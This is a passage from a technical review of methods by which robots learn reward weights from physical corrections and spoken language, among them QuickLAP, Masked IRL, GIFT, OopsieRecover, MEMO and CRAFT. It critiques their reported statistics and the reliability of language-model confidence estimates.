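| Robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% | 56% |

Abi Nader and colleagues state that QuickLAP reduces error by over 70% compared with both baselines. It does so in only one of the four driving scenes, the one with one cone and one puddle. Averaged over all four, the reductions are 59% against one baseline and 44% against the other. The result for the cone and puddle scene is also the least certain, because its reported standard error, 0.109, is larger than the mean. A standard error can't be larger than the mean when the values being averaged can't be negative, so 0.109 is probably a standard deviation or a mistake.

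Some of the advantage may come simply from taking larger steps. With α at 1, the language model can move a weight up to five times as far as the push alone can. In the puddle scene, the true weights were 20 for the cone and 1 for the puddle, so a method that moved the cone weight quickly was bound to do well. A masked update with a larger α would be a fairer comparison, since it could take equally large steps without a proposed shift.

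In the simulations, a version that left the push out of the update formula but still gave the language model the feature changes also did about as well as the full method. Its error was 0.043 on the arm and 0.202 in the four-lane scene.

### Twelve experts and fifteen drivers

In the first study with people, a pilot, 12 expert users corrected a Franka arm in the block task. They saw the desired motion, then gave three rounds of corrections by speaking while they moved the arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D desktop controller. Both versions that used language had lower error than the push alone and did about equally well, as in simulation.

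Recording the speech, transcribing it and calling the language model twice took about three to six seconds per correction. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models and faster transcription to bring this below one second. For now, the car or arm may pass the obstacle before its weights change.

The second study had 15 participants, many with technical backgrounds, who corrected the simulated car with a steering wheel and a microphone. As in most earlier studies, they first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach. The ratings are on seven-point scales:

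| Measure | Push alone | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the participant | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Worked with the participant | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Error | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than the push alone (p = 0.040) or language alone (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it above both (p = 0.022 and 0.048). They also rated it better than the push alone at understanding them (p = 0.023). Differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant. For working with the participant, Abi Nader and colleagues report an overall test of F(2,28) = 2.714 with p = 0.048, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.084, so the result is weaker than reported.

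Adding language reduced the error by 21% with real people, far less than in most of the simulations. All three methods scored below the middle of the scale on every rating, so participants found the best method only somewhat less frustrating than the others. Each participant tried each method in a different scene, which adds noise to a comparison based on 15 people.

The study does give the best evidence for using both signals, because language alone no longer matched the full method. The simulated sentences all referred to something the robot had a feature for, but real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the features directly, so more of the information came from the steering. Words also made up for a steering mistake. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle, and the words kept the robot from learning the wrong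 thing from the steering. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted this correctly because the scene contained a cone.

### Can the robot trust the stated confidence?

The formula works well only if m is accurate. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the proposed shifts are right on average and that the confidence reflects how far off they may be. They told the model to be conservative but did not measure whether it was, and they describe calibration as an open problem.

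A language model's confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models to state how likely their answers were to be right. Several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

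That pattern would be bad for QuickLAP, which relies on low confidence when a sentence is hard to interpret. Suppose the driver shouts "Watch out for that thing" and the model guesses a shift of 2 for the cone. With a confidence of 0.2, the cone weight rises by 0.66, and the push determines almost all of the change. If the confidence is 0.9 for the same guess, the weight rises by 1.98 and the push has little effect. Underconfidence on clear sentences would be less harmful, because the robot would fall back on the push.

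Smaller models would make the method faster but could make this problem worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. A robot using such a model would almost always follow the proposed shift. At a confidence of exactly 1, even the marks would have no effect, because a measurement with zero variance overrides any prior. If the first call marked the puddle as irrelevant but the model then proposed raising its weight by 2 with full confidence, the formula would still raise it by 2.

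Part of the problem seems to be how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that models hold well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that it is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the model's internal activity to align the two made the stated confidence much more accurate. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by intervening on them. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a robot calling a commercial model over the internet lacks.

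These studies used questions with known answers, but the correct shift in reward weights is unknown unless an experiment assigns people an objective, so the calibration of m is harder to check. QuickLAP's simulations would allow such a check, since they compare many proposed shifts with known weights. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest distorting the confidence values to see how much error the method can tolerate, or using conformal prediction to calibrate them.

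### Counting the push twice

Multiplying the probabilities of two signals is valid if the signals are independent given the person's weights, or if the second probability is conditioned on the first signal. Abi Nader and colleagues start with the probability of the sentence given the push, but then replace it with a bell curve for μ that is not conditioned on the push. The language model receives the feature changes before it proposes μ, so part of the evidence that the formula attributes to language comes from the push, which is already counted.

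Their results suggest that this part can be large. When the robot used only the push and the marks, its average error was 0.3687 for five of the six sentences. Only two of the six mention a cone or a construction zone, so those five include at least three vague sentences and at least one explicit one. The model's marks evidently depended on the context as much as on the words.

Giving the model the push along with the words helps when the push is right, and performance dropped when Abi Nader and colleagues hid the physical information from the model. It is risky when the push is wrong. If a driver bumps the wheel and mutters "careful", the model may propose a higher puddle weight because the car moved away from the puddle, and the robot then treats this as confirmation of the bump. Giving the model the same push without the sentence would be one way to measure the overlap, since any shift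 it still proposed could not have come from the words.

The prompts create another mismatch, because the second call shows the model the weights after the physical update, while the formula adds μ to the weights from before that update. Suppose the cone weight is 1, the push alone would raise it to 1.6, and the model's target is 3. The model outputs a shift μ of 1.4, which the formula adds to 1, so even with full confidence the weight ends at 2.4 instead of 3.

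### Remarks that match no feature

QuickLAP can only change the weights on features a designer has already supplied, whereas FLEX can also edit the list of features. Suppose a driver swerves and says "mind the cyclist", but the robot has no feature for cyclists. If the model marks the nearest substitute, such as distance from cars, the robot learns something roughly right. If the model marks nothing, every weight stays fixed and the robot learns nothing from either the push or the words. Learning nothing may be the safer mistake when no feature explains the push.

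Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, avoid hand-written features by using language to pick out the relevant parts of the robot's raw measurements. Their robot learns from demonstrations, each paired with an instruction. The state has 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. For "Stay away from the laptop", a language model should mark only the positions of the gripper and the laptop. A neural network then learns a reward R that depends on both the state and the instruction ℓ, with an added penalty:

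$$\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-r_j)\,\big|R(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - R(s\mid \ell)\big|$$

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number. The loss penalizes the network if changing the person's recorded position changes the reward for keeping away from the laptop. This makes the network less likely to link a detour round the laptop to where the person happened to be standing.

The penalty works better than deleting the unmarked numbers. With perfect marks, both beat a network that received the instruction but no marks. With marks from the language model, deletion did poorly because one wrong mark removed information the network needed. The penalty still let the network use that information if the demonstrations strongly supported it. On average, the network without marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach the same accuracy. QuickLAP's marks resemble deletion, since a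 weight wrongly left unmarked barely changes, but the mistake affects only one update.

Hwang and colleagues also measured how good the marks were:

| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" or "Table" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, after clarification | 71% | 88% |

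When the model made mistakes, it mostly marked too much. In QuickLAP, such mistakes would let through side effects of the push but would seldom block what the person meant.

For the clarification step, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. If the arm has swung wide of the table, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table." The right instruction was among the rewrites 76.4% of the time. As in QuickLAP, the movement helps to clarify the words, which then help to interpret the movement.

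On a real Franka arm, the reward learned with the language model's marks led to 44.8% less regret than the one learned without marks, and perfect marks would have reduced regret by 59.4%. Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations for this test, covering 50 preferences. So Masked IRL suits a designer who wants to train one reward model for many future instructions, while QuickLAP suits an owner who wants a single correction to take effect within seconds. Unlike QuickLAP, Masked IRL has no confidence values. Its marks are either 0 or 1, and Hwang and colleagues leave representing the language model's uncertainty about them to future work.

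## Carrying a correction over to new objects and scenes

A trajectory norm spreads a correction over the rest of one motion, but it does not help with the next motion, when the cup starts somewhere else and the laptop has moved. The correction carries over through the reward weights θ, because the robot stores only these and recomputes the features Φ from the objects in each scene. In Losey and colleagues' example, both tables count towards the same feature, so a correction at the first table also brings the arm closer to the second.

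A weight reaches exactly as far as its feature does. Suppose the owner pushes a full cup away from a laptop. Each of these features can explain the push, but they have different consequences later:

| Feature that gets the weight | Full cup near a tablet | Empty cup near the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptops | No detour | Detour |
| Distance from electronics | Detour | Detour |
| Distance from electronics, scaled by how full the cup is | Detour | No detour |

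The push alone doesn't determine which feature is right, because the cup was full and the object was a laptop. In the early methods, the designer chose the feature in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a language model to choose it, by widening "laptop" to "electronics".

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that emptying the cup changes only how much its distance from the laptop matters, not what the owner values. Their robot learns a calibrated feature, a network that takes the ordinary feature value and the full state and outputs an adjusted value. When the stove is off, for example, every distance from it should get the same adjusted value. The reward weights apply to the adjusted values and can stay fixed.

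To learn each adjustment, the robot shows the person two states and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. In simulation, after the same number of preparatory questions, rewards built on these features needed about a tenth as many preference questions as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. But the robot did not fully learn that distance stops mattering when the cup is empty or the stove is off, because the randomly chosen questions covered those cases poorly.

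Twelve people then answered 100 questions on each of two features for a robot holding a utensil. Their ratings of the result levelled off after about 50 questions. Six of them wanted roughly the same relationship between the utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six described five different ones. A language model that predicted the most common preference would have been right for only half of them.

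### Matching new objects to old ones

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the features and weights alone and change how the robot describes a new scene. A language model first compares a person's demonstrations with what an ordinary planner would have done and writes down the likely intent, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. In a new scene, it matches each object to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a distractor. If f is this matching, the robot scores a new trajectory ξ′ as

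$$\tilde R(\xi') = R_\theta\big(f(\xi')\big)$$

A tablet beside the route is then treated as the laptop and given the laptop's reward weight, while all positions stay the same. An empty cup could be treated as a distractor if it is identified as empty in the scene description. The tests used rewards learned from demonstrations, but the method would work the same way with a reward learned from corrections.

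Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The robot had to predict which of two trajectories the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best method by 7% on placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer. When the person had packed a paintbrush as an art supply, one competing method favoured a broomstick because it looked similar, and another favoured a toothbrush because its name was similar. Modelling clay also belonged in the bag, but it resembles a paintbrush in neither appearance nor name.

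The matching is all or nothing, so the robot can't give a tablet less weight than the laptop it is matched to, as with a feature that FLEX has widened. Amin and colleagues prove a bound on the error that matching introduces, but they measure that error against the score the learned reward would have given the unmatched scene. They already distrust that score, so the bound doesn't show how close the robot is to what the person wants.

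### A mug and a coffee machine

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, attach an explicit condition to each lesson. Their robot runs a vision-language-action policy that never changes. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over the arm, describes the correction in words and assigns it to a type, such as avoiding the steam handle. A vision-language model picks out the objects and parts involved, and the system locates them as sets of points in space. The model then receives the paths of these points before and during the correction and writes a short program. OopsieRecover uses costs, but as a reward the program has the form

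$$R_c = -G\,(V + \lambda T)$$

G is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. V measures how badly the motion violates the lesson, and T measures lack of progress on the task.

The system then checks the program against the recording. The product G × V must be higher on average before the takeover than during it, and it must pass a threshold at some moment before the takeover. The threshold is the lowest value of G × V in the last stretch before the takeover, counting only moments when G was 1. If the program fails a check, the model revises the condition, the measure or both. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot uses the latest version even if it still fails.

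In a new scene, the model uses marked pictures from the old scene to find the same objects. Whenever G × V passes the threshold, the robot samples several short action sequences, predicts how each would move the points, and carries out the one with the highest R_c.

The condition makes this program generalise differently from a reward weight. Suppose a robot placing a mug on the tray is about to knock it against a coffee machine's steam handle, and the owner moves the mug clear.

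A robot with a distance feature starts with a weight of 0 on the mug's average distance from the machine, in decimetres, and a weight of −1 on the path length, in metres. The correction raises the average distance from 2.0 to 2.6 and barely changes the path length. With α at 0.5, the distance weight rises to 0.3.

For the conditional program, G is 1 when the mug is within 15 centimetres of the tray. V is how far, in centimetres, the mug is inside a 5-centimetre margin around the handle. If the mug was 4, 3 and then 2 centimetres from the handle just before the takeover, V was 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 1.

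| New scene | Distance weight | Conditional program |
|---|---|---|
| Mug goes on the tray, machine now at the other end of the counter | Keeps clear, perhaps by more than necessary | Keeps clear of the handle |
| Mug goes to a table, machine well away from the route | Takes a needless detour | Correctly does nothing |
| Mug goes to the sink, past a machine whose handle sticks out 25 cm from the tray | Favours routes further from the machine | Does nothing, and the mug hits the handle |

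In the table scene, suppose the direct route is 1.0 metre long and averages 5 decimetres from the machine, while a detour is 1.5 metres long and averages 7. The direct route scores 0.3 × 5 − 1.0 = 0.5 and the detour scores 0.3 × 7 − 1.5 = 0.6. The robot therefore travels 50% farther to avoid a machine that was never in its way, because its feature rewards extra distance without limit. In the sink scene, the program fails because its condition for applying the correction includes the tray. Its checks could not have revealed this mistake, since the mug was near the tray whenever the owner stepped in. A distance feature that levelled off would fix the first mistake and a wider condition would fix the second, but nothing in the one correction indicates that either change is needed.

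#### Results in new kitchens

Bahety and colleagues gave five to eight corrections for each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Fine-tuning the policy on the same corrections helped when the robot started from the recorded situations, but not when the objects or the kitchen changed. OopsieRecover did significantly better than all the other methods in both of those cases. In a separate test on placing a mug, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many. The simulated robot used the simulator's physics to predict the results of its actions, which a real robot can't do.

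On a real robot arm, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. It was significantly better in the original arrangement and in new scenes. When only the objects' positions changed, it was not significantly better than the uncorrected policy.

The steam-handle test is closest to the example above. After a single correction, the researchers steered the robot towards the handle in ten new simulated scenes, and the program prevented the collision every time. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 70%, and the test did not measure how often the program would intervene needlessly. Bahety and colleagues add that the programs cannot represent contact forces or physical properties the robot can't observe, which would include whether a lidded mug is full.

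### Lessons stored as rules and code

Other systems carry corrections over without learning a reward. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes one called DROC, in which a language model decides whether a spoken correction concerns the plan or the movement. DROC stores what it learns from plan corrections as sentences, for example that the robot can hold only one thing at a time or that the user wants stationery in the white drawer. It stores what it learns from movement corrections as numbers, such as where to grasp a handle and how far to pull it.

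For a new task, DROC uses a model to pick past tasks with a similar meaning, then compares images of the objects. It needs the images to choose a grasp because "open the drawer" can describe a drawer with a knob or one with a horizontal handle. On new tasks that called for a stored lesson about the plan, DROC needed 0 to 0.67 corrections on average, depending on the type of lesson, while a version that reused saved plans needed 1 to 1.5. These averages come from only three trials per scenario.

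A correction stored as a sentence has no numerical weight, so the robot can't use it to decide how long a detour to take for the white drawer. A reward would handle that trade-off better, but how far to pull a drawer is a matter of skill and doesn't belong in a reward.

Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, go further in the direction of skills with a system called MEMO. It stores paraphrased corrections together with code templates from subtasks that succeeded. It labels each entry with an action and the objects involved, and scores its relevance to a new subtask by

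$$r = \frac{\lambda_1 \cos(\text{actions}) + \lambda_2 \cos(\text{objects})}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

where each cosine measures how similar two labels are in meaning. The owner's correction of the mug would go under "place" and "mug, coffee machine". It could come up again when the robot places a bowl in a microwave, because the action matches. Some lessons get a shared label that makes them available for any task. A complaint that the arm hit the table can become a general rule to move at a safe height.

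MEMO also merges related entries from different tasks and discards those that conflict with code that worked. After twenty people gave 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 78% of the time on five new simulated tasks, compared with 42% for the next-best method. Without merging, the robot's success rate at pouring from a can fell from 100% to 40%, because it retrieved corrections that had nothing to do with pouring.

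On a real Franka arm, where people could add up to five corrections per attempt, the results on the same five tasks were closer:

| Method | Success | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MEMO | 88% | 1.52 |
| MEMO without merging | 84% | 2.20 |
| A version of DROC with the same stored feedback | 60% | 2.76 |

Discarding corrections that conflict with working code makes sense for opening a door but is risky for preferences. If one person wants mugs on the left of the tray and another wants them on the right, this rule would discard the second person's correction because it conflicts with code that satisfied the first.

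The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding model every stored rule before each task, without selecting among them. With six participants, requests for human help on a second, related task fell from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial when the robot kept the rules from the first. This may work less well as the number of rules grows, since Christie and colleagues point to evidence that language models do worse with longer inputs.

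### Doubt about how far a lesson reaches

*CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a correction's reach as the set of situations to which it should apply. In its example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person objects, "Not there." The rule could be to keep drinks away from the laptop or away from the edge. If the laptop later moves to the middle of the table, the first rule allows the glass in its old spot but not beside the laptop, while the second allows it beside the laptop but not in its old spot.

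Losey and O'Malley's covariance matrix can represent this kind of doubt when the laptop and the edge are both features. Most of the newer systems commit to one interpretation:

| System | What determines the reach | What happens to other interpretations |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT | A language model's statement of intent and matching of objects | It runs the matching ten times and keeps only the commonest result |
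| OopsieRecover | The person's choice of type and the model's condition | Each revision replaces the last program |
| DROC | A language model's summary and choice of similar tasks | It does not keep them |
| MEMO | Labels, similarity scores and merging | It discards entries that conflict with working code |
| CRAFT | Several predictors, weighted by their past accuracy | They keep some probability |

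Agreement across GIFT's ten runs could provide a rough measure of doubt, since a tablet that counts as the laptop in only six runs is an uncertain match. But GIFT takes the most common result, which hides the disagreement, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not calibrate its confidence or abstain in uncertain cases. *Pack It My Way* (2026) describes a packing robot that also commits to one interpretation. It stores a corrected placement as a relation to two other objects and applies that relation after they have moved, although the person may have cared about a fixed spot instead.

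CRAFT combines three predictors of whether a placement is acceptable. The first holds a probability for each of about 1,800 possible rules, the second fits a simple statistical model to the facts of the scene, and the third looks up similar past cases. CRAFT gives more weight to predictors that assigned high probability to earlier verdicts. If the robot has already had a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, CRAFT relies on memory alone.

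If the rule predictor is used alone and starts with equal probability on the laptop rule and the edge rule, the objection leaves them equal because it fits both. Once the laptop has moved, each of the two spots has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and the robot asks. The answer labels both available spots. CRAFT assumes that 5% of verdicts are wrong, so each label favours the right rule by 19 to 1, and together they favour it by 361 to 1.

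#### The price of a question

In Zhang and colleagues' scoring, the robot gains 1 point for an acceptable placement, loses 1 for an unacceptable one, and gets 0 for doing nothing. It loses 0.5 points for each question and may ask at most three in a series of 36 scored jobs. It asks when its best option has between a 25% and a 75% chance of being acceptable. The upper limit fits this scoring because acting with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, which equals the most it can earn by asking, 1 − 0.5, when p = 0.75.

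They simulated 150 sites, each with its own hidden rule:

| | Points per job, new scenes | Points per job, repeated scenes | Wrong placements per 100 jobs (new, repeated) | Questions per series (new, repeated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, may ask | 0.532 | 0.651 | 13.0, 7.1 | 2.79, 2.15 |
| CRAFT, may not ask | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4, 6.9 | None |
| CRAFT, may ask | 0.583 | 0.681 | 11.1, 5.2 | 1.65, 1.31 |
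| Robot that knows the rule | 0.864 | 0.853 | Not reported | None |

In new scenes, the questions added about 1.5 points per series, before subtracting about 0.8 points in penalties for asking them. A penalty of roughly 0.9 points per question would have eliminated the net gain. The researchers chose the penalty, and they caution that counting questions does not measure human effort. The calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues require far more answers, since people gave up to 100 for a single feature in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes, but a robot can reuse the result in later tasks.

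Zhang and colleagues also compared CRAFT with a leading language model that kept its own examples and rules, using a simulated robot that pushed objects. CRAFT completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably and asked 6 optional questions, while the language model completed 94 and asked 11. But the language model attempted 9 wrong actions, compared with CRAFT's 13. A program gave all the feedback as verdicts on placements, so CRAFT learns what is acceptable but not how much a person would give up to get it.

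Stored lessons can also go out of date. When the hidden rule changed without warning and scenes repeated, CRAFT relied on verdicts from before the change and scored slightly below memory alone, at 0.298 points per job compared with 0.317. A separate test deleted old approvals when a new objection contradicted them, but this closed only about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the new rule.
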